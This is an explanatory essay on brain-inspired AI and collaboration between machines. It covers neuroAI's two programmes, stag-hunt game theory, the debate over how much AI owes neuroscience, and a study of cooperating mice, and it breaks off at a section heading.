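# Brain-inspired AI and artificial collaboration: the evidence, its limits and what it means for oversight

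## Brain-inspired AI and what collaboration asks of a machine

NeuroAI combines neuroscience and artificial intelligence. The term was rare before about 2019, and it covers two programmes. In the first, neuroscientists use artificial neural networks as models of the brain. If a hypothesis about how neurons compute a task is right, a network built on it should be able to perform that task. In the second, engineers try to use ideas from neuroscience to build better AI systems. *NeuroAI*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, makes this distinction. It excludes the use of AI to process laboratory data, such as software that tracks an animal's movements on video, because that differs little from using AI in any other science.

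*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), a paper that grew out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, treats the two directions as one programme. Machines that work together belong to the engineering direction, which builds AI systems on principles taken from neuroscience. In its narrower sense, neuroAI means only this direction. The practice goes back to at least 1958, when Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a simple neural network based on a 1943 model of the neuron. It learned from data instead of following explicit instructions. Convolutional networks, which power many image-recognition systems, are modelled on the organisation that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the visual cortex. Researchers disagree about how much more AI can gain from copying brains. Some now propose that the principles a machine needs to collaborate can be found in brains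 and bodies.

### What a machine can copy

AI systems described as "brain-inspired" may borrow anything from a single formula to the wiring of an entire insect brain. These borrowings are easier to judge when arranged by how closely they follow the original.

Learning rules are the loosest kind of brain inspiration, since a designer can put one into a network that resembles a brain in no other respect. Brains learn largely by changing the strength of synapses, the junctions between neurons. Nearly every artificial neural network does something similar with its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. A more faithful copy also imitates neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that adjust how whole regions of the brain respond and learn. Many dopamine neurons signal the gap between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, and that signal controls how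 much certain synapses change. Zador and colleagues stress that neuromodulators determine whether learning happens as well as how much, and that this varies by region.

The brain also divides work among specialised modules. The hippocampus, deep in the brain, stores a single episode after one or a few exposures, while the neocortex slowly extracts what many episodes have in common. The brain divides the control of movement in a similar way. The reflex that holds the eyes steady when the head turns acts in about 10 milliseconds. If new glasses make this reflex inaccurate, the cerebellum recalibrates it over hours or days, then passes the corrected setting to the fast circuit. An engineer who copies this arrangement builds separate parts for quick reactions and slow learning, and connects them.

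Spiking neural networks imitate neurons more closely than ordinary artificial networks do. Ordinary artificial units pass on continuous values, while neurons are silent most of the time and send brief pulses whose timing carries information. Spiking networks also communicate in pulses, and on a chip such as Intel's Loihi 2 they compute only when a pulse arrives. The main argument for this design is that it uses less energy. Any claim that it also helps a machine work with a partner would need separate evidence.

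Embodiment means having a real or simulated body whose senses, movements and needs shape what the system learns. An owl locates a mouse partly from the tiny delay between the sound reaching one ear and the other. The shape of its head sets that delay, so its brain has solved a problem specific to its body. Needs shape learning too, as when toddlers learn to keep away from hot stoves, to seek food and comfort, and to expect consequences when they hurt someone. Zador and colleagues are rightly cautious in saying that comparable internal goals "may be essential" if artificial agents are to learn in complex surroundings without exhaustive training data.

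Copying the brain's wiring diagram is the closest form of imitation. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Researchers have mapped the fruit fly's brain, with roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and early simulations based on the map have produced plausible patterns of movement. To get behaviour from a map, modellers also need to know how the neurons respond and to have a working model of the body. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) discusses "embodied digital twins", simulations of an animal's nervous system in a simulated body. It argues that brain data constrain a model more tightly than behaviour alone, but concedes that the value of such twins for safety rests on assumptions that are hard to evaluate. The most complete maps are also of the wrong animals for studying collaboration. Zador and colleagues expect a coarse twin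 of the mouse brain to be feasible within five years and a primate twin in ten.

These borrowings are independent. A system can have a spiking network without a simulated body, or the reverse. Much of mainstream AI already uses the looser borrowings. Readers therefore learn little from the label "brain-inspired" unless they also know which part the designer copied and what an ordinary system would have had in its place.

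### Coordination, cooperation and collaboration

Two removal men carrying a piano down a staircase coordinate by fitting their steps to each other's. They also cooperate, because both gain when the piano arrives intact. But the customer, not the two men, chose what to move and where. The men would be collaborating in a fuller sense if they went into business and decided together what sort of firm to run.

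The three don't always occur together. Fencers coordinate closely without any common gain, while animals that share food cooperate but hardly need to match their movements. Musgrave, who writes about the roots of human collaboration in other primates, holds that collaboration requires at least that two or more individuals coordinate their actions towards a common goal. The removal men already meet that standard.

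A more demanding definition comes from the Ernst Strüngmann Forum, which brings researchers from different disciplines to Frankfurt for a week of discussion. The programme for its May 2022 meeting, *How Collaboration Arises and Why It Fails*, defines collaboration as "cooperation between agents toward mutually constructed goals". Under this definition, the agents have to form the goal themselves, so sharing a goal set by a customer or an experimenter is not enough.

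In *How Collaboration Arises and Why It Fails*, the introduction to the book that followed, Verschure calls the definition a broad starting point and admits that the difference between collaboration, cooperation and collusion remains unclear. The organisers interviewed 27 people whose job is to make collaboration work, among them musicians, bankers and judges, and almost none offered a direct definition. Some of the book's historical cases also expose a serious problem with the definition's wording. The Jewish Council of Amsterdam believed it could negotiate with the German occupiers, but the occupiers dictated the terms. This was coercion, though from outside it could look like two parties working out a course of action together. The phrase "mutually constructed goals" excludes such cases only if "mutually" implies that both sides were free to refuse.

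Another chapter of the same volume, Verschure's *The Nature and Dynamics of Collaboration*, offers a simpler distinction, in which people cooperate when they work with others for their own ends and collaborate when they work with others for common ends. This is clearer, but it is still hard to say what makes an end "common". As working definitions, cooperation means acting so that two or more agents gain together, and collaboration means cooperation towards goals that the agents form together.

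Very few machines meet the second definition if it is read strictly, because a designer normally decides what counts as success and the machines then pursue it. On a looser reading, agents collaborate if they work out intermediate goals together (who lifts first, which route to take), even if someone else has set the final goal. The Strüngmann Forum left this open, and its list of questions included whether collaboration is still possible when each participant has a narrow role in a larger hierarchy of goals. Whether a machine "collaborates" may therefore depend on which reading is used.

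The volume nonetheless includes a chapter on collaboration between machines, which Paul Verschure, a neuroscientist whose group builds robots with a layered, brain-inspired control system, wrote with Ismael Freire. They call it synthetic collaboration. They imagine a colony on Mars that algorithms and robots run without human oversight, and ask what principles would keep it going. Their answer relies on integrated cognitive architectures, which combine functions such as perception, memory, goals and action in one system, as an animal does, instead of training a separate program for each task. They also hypothesize that collaboration depends critically on an agent's ability to "virtualize" its surroundings, its partners and itself, which roughly means having a model of each and running it forward in time. Of the three, modeling partners is the easiest to define precisely.

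### A stag hunt

The stag hunt is a game that philosophers and economists use to study trust. It comes from a remark by Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer if they all stay at their posts, but who will desert if a hare runs past. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) gives the game numerical payoffs. Two hunters each choose stag or hare without knowing the other's choice, and a hunter's payoff is as follows:

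| | Partner goes for the stag | Partner goes for the hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter goes for the stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunter goes for the hare | 3 | 3 |

If the partner goes for the stag with probability *p*, the stag is worth 4*p* on average, while the hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does. The stag is the better choice only if 4*p* > 3, or *p* > 3/4.

A hunter who has no idea what the partner will do, and so sets *p* at one half, expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, so the hare is the sensible choice. Two such hunters get 3 each when they could have had 4 each, though neither has made a mistake. The stag hunt differs in this way from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other no matter what the other does. In a stag hunt, nobody gains by deserting a partner who is going to turn up, so the hunters miss the stag only because they lack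 good enough reason to expect each other to turn up.

A hunter who could predict the partner's choice perfectly would get 4 whenever the partner went for the stag and 3 otherwise, which averages 3 + *p*. Without prediction, the best available average is 3 or 4*p*, whichever is larger. The value of prediction is the difference between these two averages. It is greatest at *p* = 3/4, where it is 0.75 a round, and it shrinks to zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1, because a fixed choice works just as well with a partner who always does the same thing.

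Cooperation is harder in larger groups. Suppose a stag hunt needs all ten hunters, the payoffs stay the same, and each hunter chooses independently. Hunting the stag is then worthwhile only if each hunter is about 97% likely to turn up, or 99.97% in a party of a thousand. Skyrms quotes David Hume's similar observation that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. Skyrms also shows that the stag hunt applies well beyond hunting. Suppose the players in a prisoner's dilemma have a 60% chance of another round after each one, and must choose between always betraying and cooperating until the other side betrays. With the payoffs Skyrms uses, this is a stag hunt, and cooperating is the better choice once the partner is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

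The example is limited because its rules set the hunters' goals and the value of each one. A pair that brings home the stag every time has cooperated well but constructed nothing in the Forum's sense. A test of full collaboration would have to let the hunters decide together what is worth hunting.

### How a machine might learn to hunt

An engineer could write the 3/4 rule into a machine by hand, but the systems discussed here mostly learn their behaviour, many of them by reinforcement learning. An agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this in one environment, so the results of each agent's actions change as the others learn.

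In the stag hunt, cooperation can fail because two beginners that choose at random earn 2 on average from the stag and 3 from the hare. Both drift towards the hare, which makes hunting the stag even less rewarding. Skyrms describes the same problem in whole populations, where a group of hare hunters tends to return to hare hunting after any small disturbance. With the mathematician Robin Pemantle, Skyrms found that stag hunting can spread if agents also learn whom to hunt with, and learn this faster than they change their strategy. The stag hunters then find each other and prosper, and the rest gradually imitate them. None of these agents understands its partner. Good joint results can therefore come from the way agents meet, and a researcher who credits them to something inside the agents may be mistaken.

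Memory helps an agent collaborate. A recurrent neural network feeds its past activity back into its next step, so what a partner did earlier can affect what the agent does now. A hunter with this kind of memory can detect that its partner went for the hare on each of the last three wet mornings. Recurrent networks are a standard engineering tool, but they also count as brain-like because brains contain a lot of feedback. According to Zador and colleagues, connections from higher to lower sensory areas are at least as numerous as those running the other way.

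Theory of mind is the ability to infer what another agent sees, believes, wants or intends. A hunter with theory of mind can work out that a partner behind a hill cannot see the stag and will therefore take the hare, even if the two have never hunted near a hill before. A hunter relying only on memory would need to have seen this happen before. In familiar situations the two kinds of hunter may behave identically, so it is easy to claim that an agent has theory of mind but hard to demonstrate it.

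Looking inside the machine doesn't quickly settle the matter, because a trained network spreads what it has learned over thousands or billions of weights, and none of them is labelled "partner's intention". Researchers call this opacity, meaning the degree to which people cannot tell why a system does what it does. Opacity affects oversight, which is people's ability to predict, check, correct and stop a system. A person can switch off a machine without understanding it, but checking and correcting it are difficult without some grasp of why it does what it does. When two machines adapt to each other, the overseer also has to follow how each responds to the other.

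### Three questions to ask of a study

Suppose, then, that a researcher reports that a brain-inspired agent has learned to hunt stag with a partner. How much has the study shown?

1. Did the researcher compare the brain-like part with a matched baseline, an ordinary system of similar size and training? The agent may have succeeded because it had more memory, more practice or a more generous reward. A related check is ablation, which means removing the part to see what it contributed. Ablation can mislead on its own, because a system that grew up around a part may fail without it even though an ordinary substitute would have served just as well from the start.

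2. Were the partners unfamiliar? Agents that train together for long enough become predictable to each other, and the arithmetic above puts the value of prediction close to zero in that case. Only a partner with different habits can reveal whether an agent reads others or has merely got used to one of them. A fresh copy of the old partner doesn't count.

3. Did people take part? Simulated partners are patient, and they usually learn by much the same method as the agent under test. People get tired and change their minds, and they form opinions of the machine which alter how they treat it. A study without people can still establish how a mechanism works. It cannot establish that anyone would trust the machine enough to leave the hare alone.

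## The argument for copying the brain and body, and its critics

The case for copying the brain does not start from studies of this kind. It starts from an argument, which in its barest form has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and they also cooperate.
2. They owe both abilities to the architecture of the brain and the rules by which it learns.
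3. A machine with the same architecture and learning rules should therefore have both abilities too.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a research roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, comes closest to bringing these arguments together. They take humans as their model because people cope with situations far outside their experience, explore the world safely, understand what others mean and cooperate. They trace these properties to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, but conclude only that neuroscience may hold keys to safe AI. That is a much weaker claim than that a copy would inherit the properties. Some of the paths they evaluate involve close copying, such as the embodied digital twins described earlier. Others copy very little, such as fine-tuning ordinary AI systems on brain recordings or using neuroscientists' methods to study artificial networks, so a reader can doubt that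 copying works and still support much of the roadmap.

### The embodied Turing test

In Alan Turing's "imitation game" of 1950, a human judge tries to tell a machine from a person in a written conversation. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, proposed an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from that of the living animal. The test would differ by species. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees.

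They would work up from worms and flies through fish and rodents to primates. Neuroscientists already have a lot of data on how these animals behave, and physics simulators can model realistic bodies with muscles and tendons. Laboratories could therefore score an artificial mouse against real mice and compare results with each other.

Zador and colleagues propose starting with mice, even though the goal is a machine with human abilities, because they infer that matching animals is most of the work and that the remaining step to human-level intelligence is considerably smaller. They quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old", which in his view works only because much older skills of perception and movement support it.

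Since 2022, machines have acquired abstract skills without the animal skills that Moravec thought they needed. In their 2026 workshop paper, Zador and colleagues acknowledge that language models now pass professional examinations, debug code and solve open problems in mathematics, although no robot can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. Moravec could still be right about people, but machines evidently don't have to acquire abilities in the order that evolution did, and this may be as true of cooperation as of mathematics.

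Cooperation also plays a small part in the embodied Turing test. The 2022 paper lists social interaction, alongside motor control and memory, among the things that a version of the test could measure. An artificial beaver could pass by building its dam alone. A social version would have to put it among partners, preferably unfamiliar ones, for the reasons illustrated by the stag hunt. The test also rewards similarity to real animals. If those animals desert their partners a third of the time, a perfect copy will do so too, and a machine that never deserts its partners will fail.

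### Gaps in ordinary AI

Engineers have little reason to copy a brain if another approach already works, so the case for copying one also depends on there being something ordinary AI cannot do. The 2026 workshop paper lists three gaps: AI systems handle the physical world badly, mostly stop learning once training ends, and use too much energy and data. Zador and colleagues hold that these gaps are architectural and that larger models and more data alone are unlikely to close them.

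For each gap in current AI, proponents point to something that brains do differently. Animals evolved body and controller together, and a human fingertip has roughly 240 touch receptors per square centimetre, so the hand itself does part of the work of gripping. Animals also learn by predicting what their own actions will do. A child has lifted many things before hearing the word "heavy", whereas a language model has only the words that appear around it in text. On energy, proponents put the training of a frontier language model at about 50 gigawatt-hours and the brain's consumption at about 20 watts. A brain would use about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, so one training run uses as much energy as some 14,000 brains over that period. The comparison is a little unfair, since one trained model can serve millions of people, and it has no direct bearing on whether a machine makes a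 good partner.

Zador and colleagues discuss other agents as part of the physical world. They observe that language models produce sympathetic words but don't always act on them, and they attribute this to a lack of artificial emotions, meaning states that do the job emotions do in animals. A presenter who is corrected in public feels embarrassed and avoids the mistake next time, whereas a language model apologises but has no such signal to learn from. This account of what a machine partner lacks is reasonably specific and testable. However, the paper mentions robots that collaborate with people only among its goals for ten to twenty years from now.

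Freire and Verschure, in their chapter on synthetic collaboration, object that multi-agent reinforcement learning produces "algorithmic specialists". Agents that train together in one game may become very good at it but be useless at anything else. The objection is fair for systems trained on a single game, but it applies less well to language models, which take on many kinds of task without a brain-like architecture. Teams of ordinary language-model agents already share out long jobs. So the need for breadth is no special reason to copy a brain. The gap in physical skill is also narrowing in places. The workshop paper itself mentions walking robots that cope with natural terrain and drones that race at champion level, both trained by reinforcement learning.

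### What an existence proof proves

In the workshop's longer report, published in January 2026, Fellous and colleagues call humans and animals "proofs by existence" that embodiment may play a crucial role in general intelligence. They note that every agent that everyone agrees is intelligent has a body. They therefore hypothesize that a generally intelligent agent must have a body, though a body may not be enough.

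An existence proof shows that something is possible by producing an example. Birds prove that something heavier than air can fly, but to find out whether flight needs feathers, we have to look at things without feathers. Similarly, cooperative humans are evidence that brains can produce cooperation, but we can't learn from them whether anything else can.

Simple cooperation does not require a human-like brain. The stag hunters that Skyrms and Pemantle simulated learned to hunt together without brains, and ants, with roughly a quarter of a million neurons each, run large colonies. Neither case meets the stricter definition of collaboration. Humans may well be the only clear example that does, which leaves fewer cases to reason from.

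Human brains are known to suffice only in human bodies and when other people have brought them up. Nobody proposes to build all of that, which undermines the argument that copying the brain is a safe choice even if other designs would also work. Suppose the brain, body and upbringing together have 20 features that an engineer could include or leave out. That makes 2^20 combinations, a little over a million. Humans are evidence that one of these combinations suffices, and every brain-inspired machine so far has used a different one.

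Zador and colleagues say in the 2022 paper that the greatest challenge is to identify which details of the brain's circuitry, biophysics and chemistry matter to AI and which an engineer can ignore. One of their examples shows how hard this is, though they use it to make a point about energy. Some synapses are so unreliable that they pass on only about one message in ten. Looking at such a synapse doesn't show whether its unreliability is a defect the brain has learned to live with, a way to save energy, or a source of randomness that helps the brain learn.

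Brains also have to fit inside skulls and run on food, so some of their features may solve problems that a data centre doesn't have. Rajan Lab's *Chen FENS Science Writer report* describes a discussion in which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene raised the hypothesis that brains are arranged to keep their wiring efficient. Another participant, Wang, had found in work with recent large models that fine biological detail seemed to matter less than the properties of the training data. If so, people's mental abilities may come partly from what their brains have experienced. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), however, suggests that the brain's diversity of cell types could show how to improve AI.

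The phrase "brain-like" is ambiguous because different parts of the brain do quite different jobs. *Are Recent Generative AI Models 'Thinking' Thanks to 'Brain-Inspired' Design Choices?* (2026) gives two possible meanings: like the hippocampus, which is involved in memory, or like the primary visual cortex, which processes simple visual features. A system modelled on the visual cortex may see well, but that is no reason to expect it to cooperate.

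The modern computer shows how little of the brain a partial copy can carry over. John von Neumann's 1945 report, which set out the computer's standard design, drew on what scientists then knew about the brain. According to The Transmitter, the only work it cited was Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's paper modelling the neuron. In 2022, Zador and colleagues counted this influence among neuroscience's great contributions. But von Neumann's design keeps memory separate from processing, and in 2026 Zador and colleagues blamed that separation for AI's waste of energy, because brains store and compute in the same place.

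### Same brains, different societies

The second premise is that human cooperation comes from the brain. The human brain has changed little in the past ten thousand years, but over that time people have gone from living in small bands to running joint-stock companies and postal unions. Something other than the brain must explain this growth in the scale of cooperation, and the obvious candidates are culture and institutions such as contracts, courts and money.

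The stag hunt shows how an institution does this. Suppose the village fines anyone who hunts hare 2 points. A hare is then worth 1 point instead of 3, and hunting stag becomes the better choice once the partner is more than 25% likely to turn up, down from 75%. In a party of ten, each hunter needs to be about 86% confident in each of the others, down from about 97%. If the fine is more than 3, a hare is worth less than nothing and everybody hunts stag. The fine changes what the hunters do, while their brains stay the same. Hume, after arguing that a thousand neighbours could not agree to drain a meadow, observed that governments get such things done.

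People do need brains to invent and understand fines. The workshop's longer report allows for this, as Fellous and colleagues remark that children go through a long development in which reinforcement and imitation align them to their culture. But culture is then a separate ingredient, because an engineer who copied a child's learning rules would still have to supply something for the machine to imitate. The machine would presumably learn to cheat if those around it cheated.

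The same brains also make deception and fighting possible. A hunter who can work out what a partner believes can use this to coordinate with the partner or to mislead them. Lying brings no benefit in a stag hunt, but it does in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player who understands the other better can betray them more effectively. What a machine would do with a copied ability to understand others therefore depends on its goals, which is why the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes puts so much weight on human social instincts. Good intentions are not always enough either, and Fellous and colleagues suggest that AI developers study "pathological altruism", in which people who mean well cause harm, to avoid similar failures.

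Mineault and colleagues acknowledge in their roadmap that humans go to war and often fail to cooperate across social boundaries, and they recommend copying selectively. This is sensible advice, but following it means giving up the simplest version of the argument, because engineers would need to know which parts are good, and they can't learn that from the mere existence of humans.

### How the defenders reply

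Critics of neuroAI often say that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. Zador and colleagues answer in the 2022 paper that pioneers of aviation did study birds and, more importantly, that modern aircraft designers are not aiming for bird-level flight. If designers wanted a machine that could fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch, they would do well to study birds. Zador and colleagues conclude that AI researchers should study humans and other animals because they do want to match human abilities.

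This is a good reply, but it supports copying more strongly for machines that work with people than for machines that work with each other. A robot that helps a person carry a piano has to fit in with human timing, hesitation and mistakes, such as saying "left" instead of "right". Two warehouse robots can send each other their complete plans by radio in a fraction of a second, so they don't need to guess each other's intentions from posture. A design that evolved among creatures who couldn't read each other's minds may be a poor guide to what suits these robots.

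Another reply is that nobody sensible wants to copy everything. Fellous and colleagues warn against copying brain structures for their own sake and ask for concrete hypotheses about why a structure helps. In the brain's layered control of movement, for example, quick reflexes enforce simple limits while slower regions do the planning. The mathematician John Doyle calls such limits "constraints that deconstrain", because a planner that can rely on them is free to handle other things. A robot with a reflex to loosen its grip whenever a partner pulls might therefore have more capacity left to work out where the partner wants to go, and an experiment could test this. But the hypothesis would then have to be justified without appeal to the brain, and an engineer who had never heard of the spinal cord might have proposed the same thing. In fact, Zador and colleagues suggest governing the lower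 layers with control theory, which can supply formal guarantees of safety.

On this reading, the brain is a source of ideas, and defenders can argue that it is an unusually good one. Evolution has been selecting among designs for over 500 million years, and Zador and colleagues propose in their 2022 paper to make use of the results. But evolution favored animals that left descendants, whether or not they were good partners, and an animal can leave descendants by sharing food with its kin and stealing from everyone else.

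The defenders also have reason to expect the next attempt to go better than past ones. Researchers now have the fruit fly's complete wiring diagram, probes that record thousands of neurons at once, and ways to switch particular types of cell on and off with light. These tools can at least show which features an animal's behaviour depends on, while earlier engineers had to guess which ones mattered. I expect the tools to help most with the smaller circuits.

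The reply that critics will find hardest to dismiss is that AI needs alternatives to its dominant design. Companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI, and Zador and colleagues point out that nearly all of it goes into the transformer, the design that underlies today's language models. They present their programme as a complement, so that alternatives are ready whether the present approach stalls in three years or in fifteen. Such alternatives can be worth funding even if the present approach probably won't stall. However, this argument supports funding alternatives in general, and it would apply equally to a promising design that owed nothing to neuroscience.

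### Who learned from whom

The 2022 paper set off a dispute on Twitter. According to *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience*, the participants disagreed about how much AI had taken from neuroscience and how much it should take in future. People on both sides tend to treat an answer to the first question as an answer to the second.

Part of the dispute was about authority. In *AI researchers announce NeuroAI agenda*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one commenter objected that 27 signatures do not refute the claim that a view is losing popularity. Another replied that some of the 27 hold senior posts at leading laboratories and could take the field in this direction. Both points are correct, but they don't help establish whether the direction is a good one.

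The defenders trace a history from McCulloch and Pitts through Rosenblatt's perceptron to convolutional networks, reinforcement learning and attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs how much earlier words matter to the one it is processing. The National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) gives a similar account of the early part. In the 2026 workshop paper, Zador and colleagues claim that each advance was a specific insight from a specific neuroscience finding. The 2022 paper by Zador and colleagues described attention in AI as only "loosely inspired" by attention in the brain, wording that seems to me more defensible.

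Samuel Gershman, who runs a computational neuroscience laboratory at Harvard, reviewed this history in a 2024 paper and concluded instead that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, but ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. Gershman's reason, quoted in *The promise of NeuroAI*, is that the structure of a problem constrains an algorithm more than anything else does, and engineers solve problems for a living. Algorithms that solve those problems well therefore often turn out to be good models of the brain. If so, a successful AI system may resemble a brain without having been copied from it, because both may have found the same solution to the same problem.

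The individual cases are mixed:

- The Kalman filter estimates where a moving object is from noisy measurements, giving each new measurement more weight the more reliable it is. *The promise of NeuroAI* recounts that an electrical engineer discovered it and aerospace engineers refined it before neuroscientists adopted it. This fits Gershman's account. The same essay credits neuroscientists with discovering attention, which computer scientists later rediscovered and made popular.

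- Convolutional networks are the defenders' best case. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network on Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from cats. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained such a network to read handwritten digits in 1989, using backpropagation, a method that works backwards from a network's errors to adjust its weights. The layout came from the cat, but the training method did not, and these networks came to dominate computer vision only once engineers had enough data and computing power. Zador and colleagues take the long delay as a sign that the fields were too far apart. It could equally mean that the biological idea was a small part of what was needed.

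- Reinforcement learning owes a good deal to animals, but much of the debt is to psychologists who watched behaviour, starting with Edward Thorndike in 1898. Richard Sutton published its central algorithm, temporal-difference learning, in 1988. Nine years later Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague used that algorithm to explain recordings from dopamine neurons.

Reinforcement learning is the most important case here because it separates animal behavior from the neural mechanisms that produce it, while the term "brain-inspired" covers both. An engineer can learn from what animals do without knowing how their neurons do it. Someone who wants to build a cooperative machine might make more progress by studying how people cooperate than by studying their cortex.

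### Counting citations

Either side can pick anecdotes like these to support its case. Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, looked for a more systematic answer in the citations between the two fields. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (October 2026), Duarte concludes that the connection is real and gaining momentum, but also narrow and dominated by tools. Most of what neuroscience borrows from AI is tools, while much of what AI borrows from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte adds that the actual machinery behind AI's recent achievements draws surprisingly little on neuroscience.

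Defenders of neuroAI can accept all of this. Zador and colleagues complained in 2022 that AI often takes its guidance from neuroscience findings that are decades old. Like Duarte, they think the connection between the two fields needs to be broader. If engineers have mostly used older findings, their limited borrowing so far is weak evidence about how useful the newer wiring diagrams and recordings would be.

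The Transmitter published two commentaries on the analysis. According to its summary of one, Kimberly Stachenfeld, who works on both AI and neuroscience, argues that the rising absolute number of neuro-inspired AI papers amounts to a substantial presence, and that many design choices in current AI tools parallel supposed properties of the brain. To illustrate the first point with invented figures, suppose AI researchers publish 10,000 papers in one year, of which 200 draw on neuroscience, and 100,000 some years later, of which 1,000 do. The share has halved, from 2% to 1%, while the number has grown fivefold. The number is the better measure of whether AI researchers are paying attention to neuroscience, and the share is the better measure of whether AI depends on it. Stachenfeld's point about parallels is weaker, because if Gershman's argument is right, parallels would appear even where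 nobody copied anything.

The other commentary argues that citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence, and suggests tracing the people who carried ideas between the fields. *Blinded by the cite*, in the University of Chicago Magazine, offers independent evidence for this concern. It reports on a model of how papers influence later writing, from work by the sociologist James Evans and colleagues. Discoveries that crossed disciplinary boundaries tended to have an outsized effect on what others wrote but receive fewer citations, probably because the people using an idea were socially distant from the person who had it and her allies. A 1947 paper on graphene went almost unnoticed until the 1990s, when interest in the material revived.

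Citation counts can also exaggerate influence. MIT's Picower Institute, which studies the brain, found that more than 1,680 AI-related papers had cited its researchers' work by February 2020, but it added that the figure does not show how much they had influenced AI compared with others. The result also depends on which papers are counted as neuroscience and which as AI. The highly cited papers in The Transmitter's *What are the most-cited neuroscience papers from the past 30 years?* (2025) reflect the surge in AI research, so someone who counts a borderline paper as neuroscience will reach a different conclusion about how ideas move between the fields from someone who counts it as AI.

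Researchers' careers also show how neuroscience and AI have drifted apart. David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist at Stanford and one of the 27 signatories of the 2022 paper, spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with Sussillo, traces how the two fields diverged. It suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and that neuroscience may still yield insights for AI in the long term. Duarte argues that the fields separated because the engineering of intelligent machines became a discipline with its own aims and successes. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, once showed the latest work in both fields, but by 2022, according to Zador and colleagues, it dealt almost exclusively with machine learning.

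### From past influence to future designs

Even if the defenders are right about all four of their large successes (perceptrons, convolutional networks, reinforcement learning and attention), judging the chances of the next brain-inspired idea also requires knowing how many such ideas engineers tried without result. Four successes would be an excellent record in 20 attempts but a poor one in 400. Most of the failures went uncited and were forgotten, so neither the histories nor the citation graphs contain that number. The four successes also weren't about working with a partner.

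A sceptic who argues from neuroscience's past contribution to AI has a similar difficulty. If neuroscience contributed little while researchers could record from only a few neurons at a time, it might contribute more now that they can record from many more. It also might not, since engineers have better tools too.

Forecasts are not much more reliable. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) revisits a 2014 collection of essays in which neuroscientists, many of them planners of the big projects of the time, looked ahead. One lesson Mineault draws is that we are very bad at predicting exponential technology. This applies to the workshop's expectation of a primate digital twin within ten years, and equally to its claim that scaling is unlikely to close the gaps in present AI. That claim is also a forecast, about a technology that has repeatedly moved faster than people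 expected.

An argument from the brain can help decide which experiments to fund. If an animal behaves differently with a partner when researchers silence a particular group of cells, that is some reason to build the equivalent into a machine and test whether that machine does better than one without it. The result would be the same whether the idea came from biology, engineering or a guess.

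## What recordings show when animals and trained agents cooperate

Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) report the animal half of such an experiment in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*. They trained pairs of mice to act in step, recorded from a region near the front of their brains and then silenced it. They also trained pairs of artificial agents on a simplified version of the task. The study bears on whether agents that have to cooperate come to resemble a brain without being designed to. It can't show that copying a mouse's brain helps, because the agents weren't modeled on one.

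### Mice on either side of a divider

Each pair of cagemates worked side by side in a box, separated by a transparent divider. Each side had a port for the mouse's nose at one end and a water spout at the other. The mice got most of their water in these sessions, so they had a strong reason to learn. Each mouse first learned alone that poking its nose into the port brought water. After that, neither mouse got water unless both poked within a set time of each other. The researchers set this window at 3 seconds for the first five daily half-hour sessions, 1.5 seconds for the next ten and 0.75 seconds for the last fifteen.

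When two thirsty mice poke often, some of their pokes will coincide by chance. To estimate how many, Jiang and colleagues left one mouse's pokes as they were, shuffled stretches of the other's session and counted the coincidences, repeating this 1,000 times. Of the 38 pairs, 76% (about 29) beat chance. Of those, 41% (about 12) beat it by more than four standard deviations, and the researchers called them high performers. They made up fewer than a third of all pairs. The published learning curves come from those 12 pairs, so they show what learning looks like when it goes well.

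Jiang and colleagues then checked that the mice were responding to each other. When they swapped the transparent divider for a solid, opaque one partway through a session, correct trials fell and misses rose. The transparent divider had holes near the ports, through which the mice could touch and sniff each other, so this control shows that they needed information about their partner, but not that they needed to see it. In a non-cooperation control, each mouse got water for its own pokes whatever its neighbour did. The pokes coincided no more often than chance, so working next to another mouse isn't enough to produce coordinated poking.

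In the unilateral control, one mouse got water for every poke, while the other got water only when its pokes coincided with its neighbour's. The second mouse did no better than chance, which suggests that copying the first was not enough. Jiang and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs two animals that both follow the rule. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that a mouse that can drink whenever it likes has no reason to wait, and 0.75 seconds leaves its neighbour little time to catch up. Both explanations imply that both animals have to adjust.

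Video tracking showed that the mice spent more time close to the divider as training went on, and that a mouse that reached the port area first increasingly waited there without poking until its partner came. The two also brought their noses together at the divider just before poking, and this behaviour rose by 159% over training. Early on they faced each other head-on, but later they stood at about 120 degrees, half turned towards the ports, so that they could keep in contact and still poke quickly. When the divider was opaque, the waiting and the nose-to-nose contact almost disappeared.

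### The anterior cingulate cortex

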